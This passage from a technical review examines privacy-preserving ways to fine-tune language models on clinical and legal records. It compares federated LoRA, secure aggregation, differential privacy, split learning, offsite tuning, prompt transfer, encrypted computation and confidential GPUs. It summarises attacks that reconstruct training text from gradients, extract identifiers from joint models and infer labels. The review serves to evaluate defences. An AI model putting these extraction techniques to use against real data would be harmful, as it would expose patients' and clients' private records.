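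*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, Web Conference, April 2026) reports an attack that reconstructs training text almost perfectly. The attack scored above 99 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, which measure how many single words and word pairs match the original. It worked on BERT, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2.5-7B with batches of up to eight sentences, and in most tests with up to 128.

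These results depend on several conditions:

- The server follows the protocol but is curious. It knows the base model and sees each site's gradients separately.
- The texts are short public sentences, either grammar examples or excerpts from film reviews.
- The sites train bottleneck adapters, small networks that squeeze each vector through a narrower layer and expand it again. One of them sits directly after the embedding layer, where the vectors still correspond closely to single words.
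- The experiments used only the first two layers of each model.

The paper states that the attack would not directly apply to other parameter-efficient tuning methods, so its results do not show that LoRA updates leak this much. The adapter's width also limits how many different tokens the attack can recover. On film reviews, the score for GPT-2 Large dropped to zero at batches of 64 or more. GPT-2 Large's narrower adapters are a better explanation for this than its one-directional attention, which Chen and colleagues suggest is responsible. The attack still worked on Qwen, which has the same kind of attention but wider adapters.

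In *FEDSPY-LLM*, Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026) attacked SLoRA, a LoRA variant that gives the matrices a better starting point for federated training, and FedAdapter, which uses bottleneck adapters. Their server has the same view of each site's gradients.

| Model | All weights trained | SLoRA | FedAdapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.6 | 72.5 | 49.6 |
| GPT-2 | 94.3 | 61.9 | 45.7 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 96.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 |

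*ROUGE-1 of reconstructed grammar examples in batches of four (Meerza and colleagues).*

The attack also works against a LoRA variant, but recovers much less than from full fine-tuning. For Llama 2, the ROUGE-2 score fell further, from 93.1 to 36.3, so many of the recovered words were in the wrong order, though they can still reveal a diagnosis.

Meerza and colleagues also tried to reconstruct clinical notes from MIMIC-III, in a test where all of the model's weights were trained. One reconstruction showed that a newborn boy had been admitted to intensive care and contained most of his name. Larger batches made the attack much harder. With BERT, ROUGE-1 fell from 86.6 for a single text to 50.9 for a batch of eight and 10.2 for a batch of 64. Reconstructing text from Llama 2 took 14 hours at a batch size of four, which would not deter a determined attacker.

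Both attacks reconstruct a batch from its gradient. A site in Fed-MedLoRA trains on all its notes before it sends an update, which could take about a thousand steps per pass at a batch size of four. That makes each batch's contribution harder to isolate, and neither paper's main tests cover such updates.

However, the server can also attack a long update by adding one hospital's LoRA matrices to the base model, which produces a model fine-tuned on that hospital's notes alone. Fed-MedLoRA+ already builds such a model for each hospital to calculate its weights. The server could then run the same extraction tests on the single-hospital model as on any other fine-tuned model.

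### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without having access to any individual update. Bonawitz and colleagues published the best-known version in 2017. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

| Hospital | Update | Shared with A | Shared with B | Shared with C | Sent to the server |
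|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | +10 | +7 | 22 |
| B | 2 | −10 | – | +4 | −4 |
| C | 8 | −7 | −4 | – | −3 |
| Sum | 15 | | | | 15 |

*Secure aggregation for one number in the update.*

The random numbers cancel, so the server gets the correct total of 15. In a real system, the random numbers are spread evenly over such a large range that a single masked value reveals nothing. Each site multiplies its update by its weight before masking it. If a site loses its connection, extra steps let the others remove its masks.

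Both 2026 attacks, in the form tested, need each site's own gradients, so secure aggregation blocks them. Meerza and colleagues exclude secure aggregation from their threat model, and Li and colleagues leave it to future work. Secure aggregation still reveals the sum of the sites' updates. If only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. If three take part, any two can work together to get the third's by subtracting both of their updates.

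Even without such collusion, if three hospitals each compute a gradient on eight texts, the sum is equivalent to a gradient from one batch of 24. For BERT on clinical notes, the attack's ROUGE-1 was 42.8 at a batch size of 16 and 29.8 at 32, so some of the text might still be recoverable. Secure aggregation protects a federation of three hospitals much less than one of a hundred.

Secure aggregation also limits the choice of LoRA method, because the server can only add the sites' updates together. Fed-MedLoRA, FFA-LoRA, RoLoRA and CFLoRA need only these sums. Fed-MedLoRA+ has to test each site's update separately, so the published version does not work with secure aggregation. FLoRA is worse because the stacked matrices it sends back contain every hospital's contribution, which exposes each one to all the partners as well as the server. CFLoRA therefore offers a confidential federation both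 exact averaging and compatibility with secure aggregation.

### Noise on the updates

Differential privacy can limit what the combined updates and the finished model reveal. In the simplest arrangement, each hospital trains with DP-SGD. Its privacy guarantee then covers everything it sends, even if the server inspects individual updates, provided the accounting includes every round. A patient treated at two hospitals has a weaker guarantee. If each hospital trains at ε = 1, adding the two values gives a combined ε = 2.

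When ten equally large hospitals each add enough noise to protect their own updates, the average contains about √10, or 3.2, times as much noise as DP training on the pooled notes would add. Secure aggregation can remove this extra noise. Since the server sees only the total, each hospital can add a share of the noise, and the shares add up to the amount needed. This works only if enough hospitals add their shares honestly and keep them secret.

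Another option is to protect each hospital as a unit, so that nobody can tell whether it took part. Protecting whole participants this way suits federations of many thousands of phones. With three hospitals, however, each supplies about a third of the average, and enough noise to hide that contribution would ruin most models.

LoRA adds a difficulty of its own. If a site adds noise N to B and noise M to A, the product becomes

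(B + N)(A + M) = BA + BM + NA + NM

and the last term multiplies noise by noise. Freezing A, as in FFA-LoRA, leaves only BA + NA.

Li and colleagues tested Fed-MedLoRA with added noise. Each site clips its matrices to length C and adds noise with standard deviation σC to every entry. Accuracy barely changed at σ = 0.001 and fell by about 5% at σ = 0.01. They computed no ε and state that they do not claim a differential privacy guarantee.

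The noise could not give a useful differential privacy guarantee. By a rough calculation, even if a record could change a matrix by no more than C, sending that matrix once at σ = 0.01 would give an ε above 5,000. The noise may still hinder some attacks, but Li and colleagues did not test any against it.

The attack papers also have weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that their attack still worked almost perfectly with noise at σ = 0.01 and mostly failed at σ = 1.5 and above, where they say the model becomes unusable. They tested no noise levels in between. In their set-up, the server adds the noise after combining the updates, so it gives no protection against a server that has already seen each site's gradients.

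Meerza and colleagues tested their attack against clipping with very light noise, and its ROUGE-1 score on film reviews fell only from 77.2 to 59.1. They call this defense differential privacy, but the noise was at most about 0.00003 times the clipping threshold, compared with at least 0.38 times for the medical chatbot with three private training stages. The result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work against enough noise to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

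### Federated legal models

*FedJudge* (2023) describes what its developers call the first federated framework for legal language models. Sites train small additions to the model, and a continual-learning step keeps local training from overwriting important knowledge in the joint model. The developers report promising results on three real-world datasets. Meerza and colleagues also cite FedLegal, a 2023 benchmark for federated legal language tasks.

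The clearest evidence on confidentiality comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*. They divided Chinese legal texts, mostly from a national competition built on published court documents, among five simulated institutions. They grouped similar texts together so that the institutions had different kinds of records. They then trained several models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA over ten rounds.

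One institution then acted as the attacker. It followed the protocol and never saw another site's update, but it had the joint model and its own files. It prompted the model with phrases from those files and recovered up to 56.6% of the identifiers that appeared in a chosen victim's records but not in its own. Names, addresses and birthdays were the most exposed.

That percentage includes lucky guesses. The attacker drew 15 answers for each phrase, and an identifier counted as recovered if any answer began with it. Only the same attack on a joint model trained without the victim's records would show how many were guesses.

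Secure aggregation doesn't help against this attack, because every partner receives the joint model, but DP training at each site does limit it. Hu and colleagues imagine a federation of courts, whose judgments are often public anyway. The attack is a bigger risk for competing law firms. If the firms advising Hallam Foods and Brightwater Dairy joined the same federation, Brightwater's lawyers would receive a model trained on the memo recommending that Hallam settle. Federation would be safer among one firm's offices if they may already read each other's files but must keep them in different countries.

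### Simulations and real deployments

The Fed-MedLoRA results and the Chinese legal results both come from simulations, in which the researchers had the datasets themselves and treated them as separate sites. Simulation is a reasonable way to compare training methods, but it leaves out much of what makes a federation difficult. Li and colleagues list unreliable networks, coordination between institutions, unequal hardware and local rules on data as difficulties, and call for trials in working hospitals.

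Hospitals have trained other kinds of models together. In 2021, Dayan and colleagues reported on a model that 20 institutions had trained to predict COVID-19 patients' oxygen needs from chest X-rays and other clinical data. Li and colleagues note that most federated work in medicine has used smaller models, such as BERT or logistic regression. That experience shows that hospitals can organise joint training, but a language model, unlike one that predicts a single number, could reproduce text from a discharge note. A federation that trains a language model therefore has to test what the joint model reproduces before sending it to every partner.

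## Tuning a provider's model without handing over the records

In federated fine-tuning, every hospital has its own copy of the model. A company that sells access to a closed model won't normally allow this, because customers with a copy could stop paying. The hospital won't send its notes to the company either. Researchers have proposed four main designs for tuning under both restrictions.

| Design | What the provider sends | What the data holder sends |
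|---|---|---|
| Split learning | The model's first layers, then results at every training step | Intermediate vectors and gradients at every training step |
| Offsite tuning | A compressed stand-in for the model | Trained layers, once |
| Prompt transfer | A small model, or nothing | A tuned prompt, once |
| Gradient-free tuning | A module that generates prompts, then a result for each trial | Trial prompts with examples to test them on |

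*What crosses between the two parties during tuning.*

### Split learning

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of vectors into another. In split learning, the data holder runs the first few layers on its own machine and sends the resulting vectors, called activations, to the provider, which runs the rest. PPFT is similar but uses a separate small encoder.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PrivTune*, combine split learning with LoRA and a new kind of noise. A training step works like this:

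1. The hospital runs a note through the first layers (three by default), which stay frozen.
2. It adds noise to the activations and sends them.
3. The provider runs the remaining layers and returns a score for every possible answer.
4. The hospital compares the scores with the correct answer, which it has not sent, and returns the gradient of the error with respect to each score.
5. The provider uses the gradient to update its LoRA matrices.

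Ordinary noise strong enough to hide the words would ruin the model's accuracy, so PrivTune chooses the direction of the noise. For each token, the software looks for a shift p* that makes its vector less like those of its nearest neighbours and more like those of tokens three steps away, meaning neighbours of neighbours of neighbours. It limits the size of the shift so that the provider's layers can still use the result. An attacker might learn to reverse a fixed shift, so the software draws a random vector p centred on p*:

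probability of p ∝ exp(−ε × ‖p − p*‖ / (S × Δ))

Δ measures how strongly the activations respond to changes in the input. S lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the token's importance to the task. Liu and colleagues intend important tokens to get less noise, but in the published formulas S grows with importance, and a larger S means more noise. This is probably a sign error, which anyone who reimplements the method should correct.

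Liu and colleagues claim a metric DP guarantee for PrivTune, but the usual proof requires the same amount of noise for every token. If the amount depends on the token, an unusually long noise vector is a clue to which token it hides, and the worst-case privacy loss has no limit. The evidence for PrivTune's privacy therefore has to come from testing it against attacks.

| ε | Accuracy, 3 local layers | Attack success, 3 local layers | Accuracy, 5 local layers | Attack success, 5 local layers |
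|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 96.3% | 82.6% | 94.8% | 52.1% |
| 80 | 95.7% | 51.4% | 93.1% | 38.9% |
| 40 | 93.5% | 41.2% | 90.0% | 25.7% |
| 20 | 90.2% | 21.0% | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 89.8% | 8.3% | 85.3% | 7.0% |

*PrivTune on film-review sentiment with Llama 3, against attacks that reconstruct the text (Liu and colleagues).*

With three local layers, cutting the attack's success to 8.3% nearly triples the model's error rate, from 3.7% to 10.2%. Small differences in the table may not mean much, because in another test the reported accuracy without noise ranged from 90.8% to 96.3% depending on a setting that should affect only the noise.

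The method uses few computing resources. With Llama 3, it needed 6.8 GB of memory, and one pass through the reviews took under nine minutes and used about 2 GB of network traffic.

The attacker in these tests knows the weights of the first layers but not how the hospital makes the noise. The second assumption is hard to defend for a published method, and *Denoising-Aware Inversion* showed that attackers who prepare for noise recover much more.

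The correct answers are also exposed. With the usual loss function, the gradient for each score is the model's probability for that answer, minus 1 if the answer is correct. Suppose the model gives four diagnosis codes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the second code is correct. The hospital sends back 0.5, −0.7, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the correct code has a negative number, so the provider can identify it. If the task is drafting discharge notes, the provider can read the signed note token by token. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists label inference among the known attacks on split learning, but none of the six attacks that Liu and colleagues ran uses this method.

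The hospital can avoid sending this gradient by running the last layers too, which leaves the provider only the middle of the model. But Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain that the provider can still attach its own copy of the last layers to the vectors it computes and read the model's next-token predictions, which largely match the hospital's text. Fine-tuning improves these predictions, so the leak grows during training. Keeping the tuned last layers secret helps little. The attack in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) works because fine-tuning changes a model so slightly that the original weights are nearly as useful to the attacker.

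Jin and colleagues propose PrivPair, in which the hospital keeps two small networks. One disguises the activations before the hospital sends them to the provider, and the other repairs what the provider returns.

| Method | Text reconstructed, counselling dialogues | Output quality, counselling dialogues | Accuracy, banking requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | – | 0.363 | 54.3% |
| Split learning, no defence | 0.990 | 0.393 | 70.9% |
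| Split learning, random noise | 0.996 | 0.391 | 52.5% |
| Split learning, PrivPair | 0.266 | 0.391 | 66.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.401 | 71.1% |

*Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first two columns are ROUGE-1, and the first gives the best of four attacks (Jin and colleagues).*

Random noise left the dialogues readable and made the banking model perform slightly worse than it did without tuning. Jin and colleagues did not test PrivTune's more selective noise.

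PrivPair's own result assumes the attacker never trained on disguised activations. Jin and colleagues argue that the provider couldn't do so, because it would need known texts matched with their disguised versions. But the hospital trains the two networks by passing public text through the provider's layers both with and without the disguise. As described, this would give the provider those matched examples, and an attack trained on them could recover far more of the text.

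In split learning, the data holder learns little about the provider's model because it sees only the outer layers and the results it receives. The provider keeps the finished model, so it can run extraction attacks to recover any text the model memorized during training.

### Offsite tuning

Offsite tuning avoids the exchange at every step. In the version that Xiao, Lin and Han (2023) introduced in *Offsite-Tuning*, the provider keeps the full model and builds a stand-in:

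1. The provider shrinks the middle of the model by leaving out layers at regular intervals. It can then train the remaining layers to imitate the original middle.
2. It sends the hospital this compressed middle, called an emulator, along with the model's original first two and last two layers.
3. The hospital trains the outer layers on its notes while the emulator stays frozen.
4. It returns the trained layers, and the provider puts them around the original middle.

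The emulator must be accurate enough to guide the training but poor enough that the hospital still needs the full model.

In early tests of offsite tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model averaged 49.0% on eight question-answering tests, compared with 42.5% before tuning and 49.9% after full fine-tuning. Without the imitation training, the average fell to 46.5%. *GradOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compresses the middle layers in a way that preserves the training signal for the outer layers, and reached 49.8% with no imitation training. The paper also reports tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but it gives no full fine-tuning scores for those, so it is unclear how far the method falls short of full fine-tuning at that size.

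Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FedProxy*, found a much larger loss on newer models.

| Method | Question answering | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| Offsite tuning, 30% compression | 62.5% | 79.6% |
| Offsite tuning, 50% compression | 61.3% | 75.2% |
| FedProxy, 30% compression | 67.5% | 89.2% |
| FedProxy, 50% compression | 66.9% | 84.5% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 69.4% | 90.7% |

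*Average accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct, with four data holders for FedProxy (Fan and colleagues).*

Fan and colleagues found that, at 50% compression, offsite tuning achieved only about an eighth of the improvement from direct fine-tuning. They were promoting a rival method, FedProxy, so they had less reason to get the best out of offsite tuning. In FedProxy, the data holders train LoRA matrices throughout the compressed model instead of training only its outer layers. The provider then copies the tuned layers over the matching layers of the full model.

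Neither method sends text or activations to the provider during training, but the layers the hospital returns can contain memorized passages. With offsite tuning, the provider can attach these layers to its copy of the emulator to recreate the exact model the hospital trained, then run extraction attacks on it. The hospital can limit this leakage by training with DP-SGD, and it adds the noise itself, so it doesn't have to trust the provider to do so. The accuracy figures above come from training without DP-SGD.

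*Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that in offsite tuning the provider runs the finished model, which exposes the data in any requests the hospital sends after tuning.

The provider reveals much more of its model than in split learning, since the hospital receives the original outer layers and a working approximation of the rest. Fan and colleagues argue that this stand-in is too weak to be worth stealing. Their half-size version of Llama 2 averaged 37.3% before tuning, compared with 50.5% for the full model. After tuning, however, the stand-in scored 86.0% on language understanding, while the full model with the tuned layers copied in scored 80.4%. For tasks like these, the hospital would do better to keep using the stand-in and not go back to the provider. On question answering, the full model still did much better, scoring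 59.4% against 42.6%.

In *Model-Based Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Transfer for Large Language Models* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the data holder trains a small prediction model with differential privacy and uploads it to the provider, which connects it to a middle layer of the language model. The method works on tables of features such as age and city. It could give a language model access to a risk score based on laboratory values, but it couldn't teach the model to write discharge notes.

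### Prompt transfer

A learned prefix is much smaller than a set of layers, but it normally works only with the model it was trained on. POST, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, gets around this in three stages:

1. The provider trains a very small model to imitate its large one and sends it to the hospital. For the 32-layer Llama 2, the small model has two layers.
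2. The hospital trains 100 prompt vectors on the small model with its own records, using DP-SGD if it wants a guarantee.
3. The provider receives the vectors and uses public text to find a new prompt that has the same effect on the large model.

Stage 3 minimises

loss = (1 − α) × difference in predictions + α × difference in the prompt's effect

The first term compares what the two models predict when each has its prompt. The second compares how much each prompt changes its model's predictions. The second term matters because the small model is often wrong, and copying its answers would make the large model wrong too. Fewer than 100 public examples can be enough.

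| Task | Untuned | POST | Direct prompt tuning | POST, ε = 8 | Direct prompt tuning, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 78.7% | 90.0% | 94.8% | 89.9% | 90.6% |
| Tweet sentiment | 44.5% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 59.6% | 62.4% |
| News topics | 76.6% | 86.7% | 93.5% | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| Opinion phrases | 53.1% | 87.4% | 92.4% | 80.2% | 86.0% |
| Finding a film's director | 70.8% | 75.7% | 92.3% | – | – |
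| Finding a film's genre | 51.3% | 61.4% | 89.4% | – | – |

*Accuracy of Llama 2 7B, using the better public dataset where Wang and colleagues tried two.*

POST scored 5 to 11 points lower than direct prompt tuning on the four classification tasks without DP, and 1 to 6 points lower when both methods used it. It did much worse on the last two tasks, where the model has to write out an answer, achieving only about a quarter of the improvement from direct prompt tuning. Those answers are short, such as a director's name, and a discharge note is far longer, so these results are discouraging for a hospital that wants the model to draft notes.

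The choice of public text also affects the results. For opinion phrases with DP, one public dataset gave 80.2% and the other 68.9%. The provider has no private records to test on, so the hospital would have to tell it which prompt works better.

The provider sees the prompt vectors and can use them to try to infer whether a particular record was used in tuning, an attack called membership inference. In a test on a smaller model, RoBERTa-base, the attack reached an AUC of 0.561 without differential privacy and 0.526 with it at ε = 8, both close to guessing. The hospital learns little about the large model from the two-layer imitation, which is designed to perform poorly. Later requests still reach the provider as text, a problem Wang and colleagues leave to other methods.

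*DP-OPT* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does the same job with a prompt made of words and needs no help from the provider. A language model on the data holder's machine reads training examples and writes an instruction for the task, which the data holder then uses with the provider's model. In tests without DP, instructions written by the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna often worked better on a stronger model than on Vicuna itself. Accuracy at identifying disaster reports rose from 61.7% with Vicuna to 77.0% with OpenAI's closed model DaVinci-003.

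But one of these instructions contained three training examples copied word for word, with only the capitalisation changed. With patient records, such copying would send part of a note to the provider. The DP version divides the examples into many separate groups, gets a suggestion based on each group, and combines the suggestions in a noisy vote, so a phrase from one patient's note is unlikely to win.

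Wang and colleagues compared DP-OPT and POST on Llama 2 at ε = 8. On film-review sentiment, DP-OPT scored 72.6%, below the untuned model's 78.7%, while POST scored 89.9%. However, they wrote DP-OPT's instructions with GPT-2, which is much worse at writing than Vicuna. The comparison shows that DP-OPT needs a capable local model, but it doesn't show that DP-OPT fails when it has one. Even a good instruction can hold only a small part of the information in 10,000 notes.

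### Gradient-free tuning

A data holder can also search for good prompt vectors by trial and error. It tries a set of random vectors, keeps those that give the best answers, and draws the next set from around them. This requires no gradients, so the provider can keep all the model's layers. But the search often fails when used alone. In tests with Llama 2 7B on four commonsense tasks, it lowered average accuracy from 8.7% to 2.7%.

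*CBP-Tuning* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes the search easier by having the provider first train a small network, the prompt generator, on public text from the field. For medicine, this text consisted of about 106,000 examples, mostly examination questions. The generator combines the user's input with a vector of 500 numbers and produces ten prompt vectors. The data holder then searches only for the best values for these 500 numbers. In the commonsense tests, the search used 16 examples and at most 300 calls to the model.

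| Model | Untuned | Prompt tuning on public data | Provider's stage only | With the data holder's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% | 17.9% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.0% | 16.9% | 48.7% | 50.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 39.1% | 59.5% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

*Average accuracy on six sets of medical and biological multiple-choice questions (Zhao and colleagues).*

Nearly all the improvement comes from the provider's training on public data, and the data holder's search adds only 0.9 to 4.4 points. The questions have four options, so Llama 2 7B's final score is barely better than guessing. It scored 1.5% before tuning, probably because it mostly failed to answer in the required format. These results compare the method with prompt tuning on public data, not with direct fine-tuning on the data holder's own examples.

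Zhao and colleagues say that users don't have to upload private data, but their procedure seems to contradict this. It scores each trial vector by running the provider's model on the data holder's own examples and measuring the error in the answers. If the provider hosts the model, it receives those examples several hundred times. A hospital could run the search on synthetic notes instead, but would lose some accuracy. The hospital would learn almost nothing about the provider's model beyond the prompt generator.

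### Using these designs with existing services

Commercial fine-tuning services, such as Google Cloud's and the one OpenAI is closing, generally need training examples as readable text. Wang and colleagues note that NVIDIA's NeMo service could tune prompt vectors but also required customers to share their data.

Split learning, offsite tuning and POST all require the provider to send out part of its model or a model trained to imitate it. CBP-Tuning requires the provider to supply a prompt generator and accept vectors as input. A hospital can't add any of this to an ordinary fine-tuning service by itself. Experiments with these four designs mostly used open-weight models in place of closed ones, and a hospital that can run an open-weight model would be better off tuning it in-house.

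DP-OPT is the exception because it works with any service that accepts text prompts and doesn't use the provider's fine-tuning service. A hospital that needs to fine-tune a closed model can upload de-identified or synthetic notes instead of the original records.

If the hospital uploads real notes, its protection depends on its contract with the provider. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's claim, which they looked up in April 2025, that it deletes user data within 30 days. Terms like this can change and may differ between products, so the hospital should check the current ones for the service it plans to use. The contract should specify how long the provider keeps training files, prompts and outputs, who may read them, and whether the provider may use them to train other models. It should also cover the tuned weights, which may contain memorized passages.

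## Encrypted computation and protected hardware

When a hospital rents a computer to train a model, the computer's operator can normally read the patient notes used for training. Two techniques prevent this. Encrypted computation trains the model on encrypted notes without giving the computer the key. Protected hardware decrypts the notes only inside an isolated part of the processor, and the hospital can check which program is running there before it sends the key.

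### Adding and multiplying encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. In a toy version, the hospital's secret key is 734,281. To encrypt a number below 100, the hospital adds a random multiple of 100, called the noise, and a random multiple of the key. To decrypt, it divides by the key, takes the remainder and keeps the last two digits.

| | Number | With noise | What the server has |
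|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 3 | 203 | 203 + 5 × 734,281 = 3,671,608 |
| Second input | 4 | 104 | 104 + 8 × 734,281 = 5,874,352 |
| Sum | 7 | 307 | 9,545,960 |
| Product | 12 | 21,112 | 21,568,317,798,016 |

*A toy homomorphic scheme. Real schemes use polynomials with thousands of coefficients and are far harder to break.*

The server adds or multiplies the large numbers in the ordinary way, and the hospital decrypts the sum to 7 and the product to 12. But multiplication makes the noise grow quickly. If the server multiplied the product by the first input again, the noisy value would be 21,112 × 203 = 4,285,736, which is larger than the key, and the hospital would decrypt 31 instead of 36. Before the noise gets that large, the server has to run a slow procedure called bootstrapping, which reduces the noise without decrypting anything.

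Matrix multiplication suits homomorphic encryption because it needs only addition and multiplication. Softmax is harder because it takes exponentials of the attention scores and divides each by their sum, and software normally subtracts the largest score first to keep the numbers manageable. A server that can only add and multiply has to approximate the exponential, the division and the search for the largest score, each with a long series of multiplications, which requires more bootstrapping.

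One solution is to replace softmax. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FELID*, use a substitute from *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024):

output = Σ exp(−‖q − kⱼ‖² / 2√d) vⱼ

This formula needs no division by a sum and no maximum. Its exponent is never positive, which makes the exponential easier to approximate with a polynomial. However, a model built with softmax needs further pretraining before it works well with the new formula.

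Another solution is to send the difficult steps back to the hospital, which decrypts the numbers, applies the exact function and encrypts the result again. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) compares this with a version that uses polynomials throughout. The polynomial version could run a single block of the model, but when configured to run blocks in sequence, it exceeded the GPU's 80 GB of memory before doing any useful arithmetic.

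### Splitting numbers between two parties

Multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking shares and gives one to each party. Suppose we keep only the last two digits of any total. A hospital can then split 3 into 58 and 45, and 4 into 91 and 13. One party adds 58 + 91 = 149 and the other adds 45 + 13 = 58. The two results add up to 207, whose last two digits give 7. Secure aggregation applies the same idea to sums of model updates.

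Multiplication is harder because it involves terms such as 58 × 13, whose factors belong to different parties. A dealer therefore hands out shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product. To multiply x = 3 by y = 4, the parties reveal only x − a and y − b. If a = 10 and b = 7, these are −7 and −3, and

xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + ab = 21 − 49 − 30 + 70 = 12

Each party can do its part of this calculation with its own shares. But a dealer who secretly told one party the value of a would also reveal x to that party.

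Multiplying two hidden numbers requires an exchange of messages, and comparing them requires several. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting traffic during LoRA training. In one training step on short film-review sentences, each party's traffic was 25.9 GB. Softmax and GELU, nonlinear functions that the model applies between matrix multiplications, accounted for 18.4 GB of this in the forward pass alone. The linear layers needed only 0.7 GB, because multiplying by the model's public weights requires no messages.

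### Encrypted LoRA training in 2025 and 2026

In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) tested the design that sends nonlinear steps back to the data holder. The server multiplies encrypted vectors by the model's public weights, while the data holder keeps the LoRA matrices and does the rest of the computation.

| | Frery and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
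|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Homomorphic encryption with help from the data holder | Homomorphic encryption, all training on the server | Multi-party computation |
| Model | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | BERT-style, two layers | RoBERTa-large, LoRA on the last eight layers |
| Hardware | One laptop GPU | One H200 GPU | Two servers with an A100 GPU each |
| Text per step | 16 tokens | 16 texts of up to 128 tokens | 32 reviews of about 100 tokens |
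| Time per step | 57 min 38 s | 10 min 51 s | 4 min 43 s |
| Protected result | Perplexity 1.239 (simulated) | Average score 0.746 | Accuracy 90.3% |
| Ordinary result | Perplexity 1.238 | Average score 0.750 | Accuracy 92.0% |
| One pass over 15 million tokens | 103 years | 55 days | 15 days |

*Encrypted LoRA training. The last row is a rough estimate for 10,000 discharge notes, cut into pieces of the length tested.*

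Encryption reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests, but it was slow, even with models much smaller than a hospital would want. Frery and colleagues point out that many servers could share the work. But a hospital could train a 1-billion-parameter model without encryption on a laptop GPU like the one in their test, judging by the memory the federated tests needed. Their perplexity figure comes from an unencrypted run that rounded numbers the same way as the encrypted version, and they compared the two for only five steps.

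Zhang and colleagues cut the time for each step of encrypted training from 5,238 seconds with the earlier method to 651 seconds on the same hardware. Bootstrapping takes 407 of those 651 seconds. However, their two-layer model only classifies and compares sentences, so it cannot write a discharge note.

The speed of Xie and colleagues' method depends on the network as well as the processors. On the short sentences, a full run of 150 steps took 2.5 hours over a fast local network and 27.7 hours over a slower link. One pass over the hospital's notes would generate about 640 TB of traffic for each party. Rare rounding failures corrupted about half of the training steps on the longer reviews. The software skips corrupted steps without reporting to either party which ones it skipped.

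Their method also protects the provider. In several earlier designs, including a form of split learning, the data holder sees intermediate results that depend on the provider's private LoRA adapter. Xie and colleagues used one batch of 32 examples to build a copy of such an adapter that gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test inputs. A provider that values its adapter therefore has its own reason to want the whole training step hidden.

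### From the hospital to a confidential GPU

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose memory is encrypted and inaccessible to the machine's operating system and administrators. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes how this separates three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

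Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP extend the protection to a whole rented computer, called a confidential virtual machine. Recent Nvidia GPUs can join the protected area. The hospital's notes would go through these steps:

1. **Encryption.** The hospital encrypts the notes on its own machine, keeps the key and uploads the encrypted file.
2. **Measurement.** The cloud company starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads, and the GPU starts in its protected mode.
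3. **Remote attestation.** The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, and the GPU supplies a signed report of its own. The hospital checks that both reports are genuine and recent, and that the fingerprint matches software it has approved.
4. **Key release.** The hospital sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.
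5. **Training.** The virtual machine decrypts the notes and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU then runs ordinary LoRA training.
6. **Return.** The virtual machine encrypts the finished LoRA file with the hospital's key and sends it back.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not that the program is safe. Software that copies notes into an unprotected log would pass attestation if the hospital had approved it, so someone the hospital trusts needs to read the code. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the strength of the evidence depends on the TEE and on the manufacturer's system for issuing signatures. The virtual machine deserves particular attention because it holds all the sensitive data before the GPU gets it and controls how the GPU is set up (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025).

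A provider could also load a closed model's weights into the protected area after checking the software. The hospital could then tune the model without seeing the weights or revealing its records to the provider, at a scale not yet possible with encrypted computation.

### What protected training costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares training on eight B200 GPUs with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology. A training step for a 41-billion-parameter model took 13.95 seconds without protection and 15.8 seconds with it, an increase of 13%. The increase was 11% for a model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only some of its weights for each token.

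The GPUs did their arithmetic as fast as before, and the extra time went to encrypting the data they sent one another. With 8-bit numbers, the first model's step took 24% longer, above the paper's headline range of 10% to 13%. The study did not measure attestation or the protected machine's startup time.

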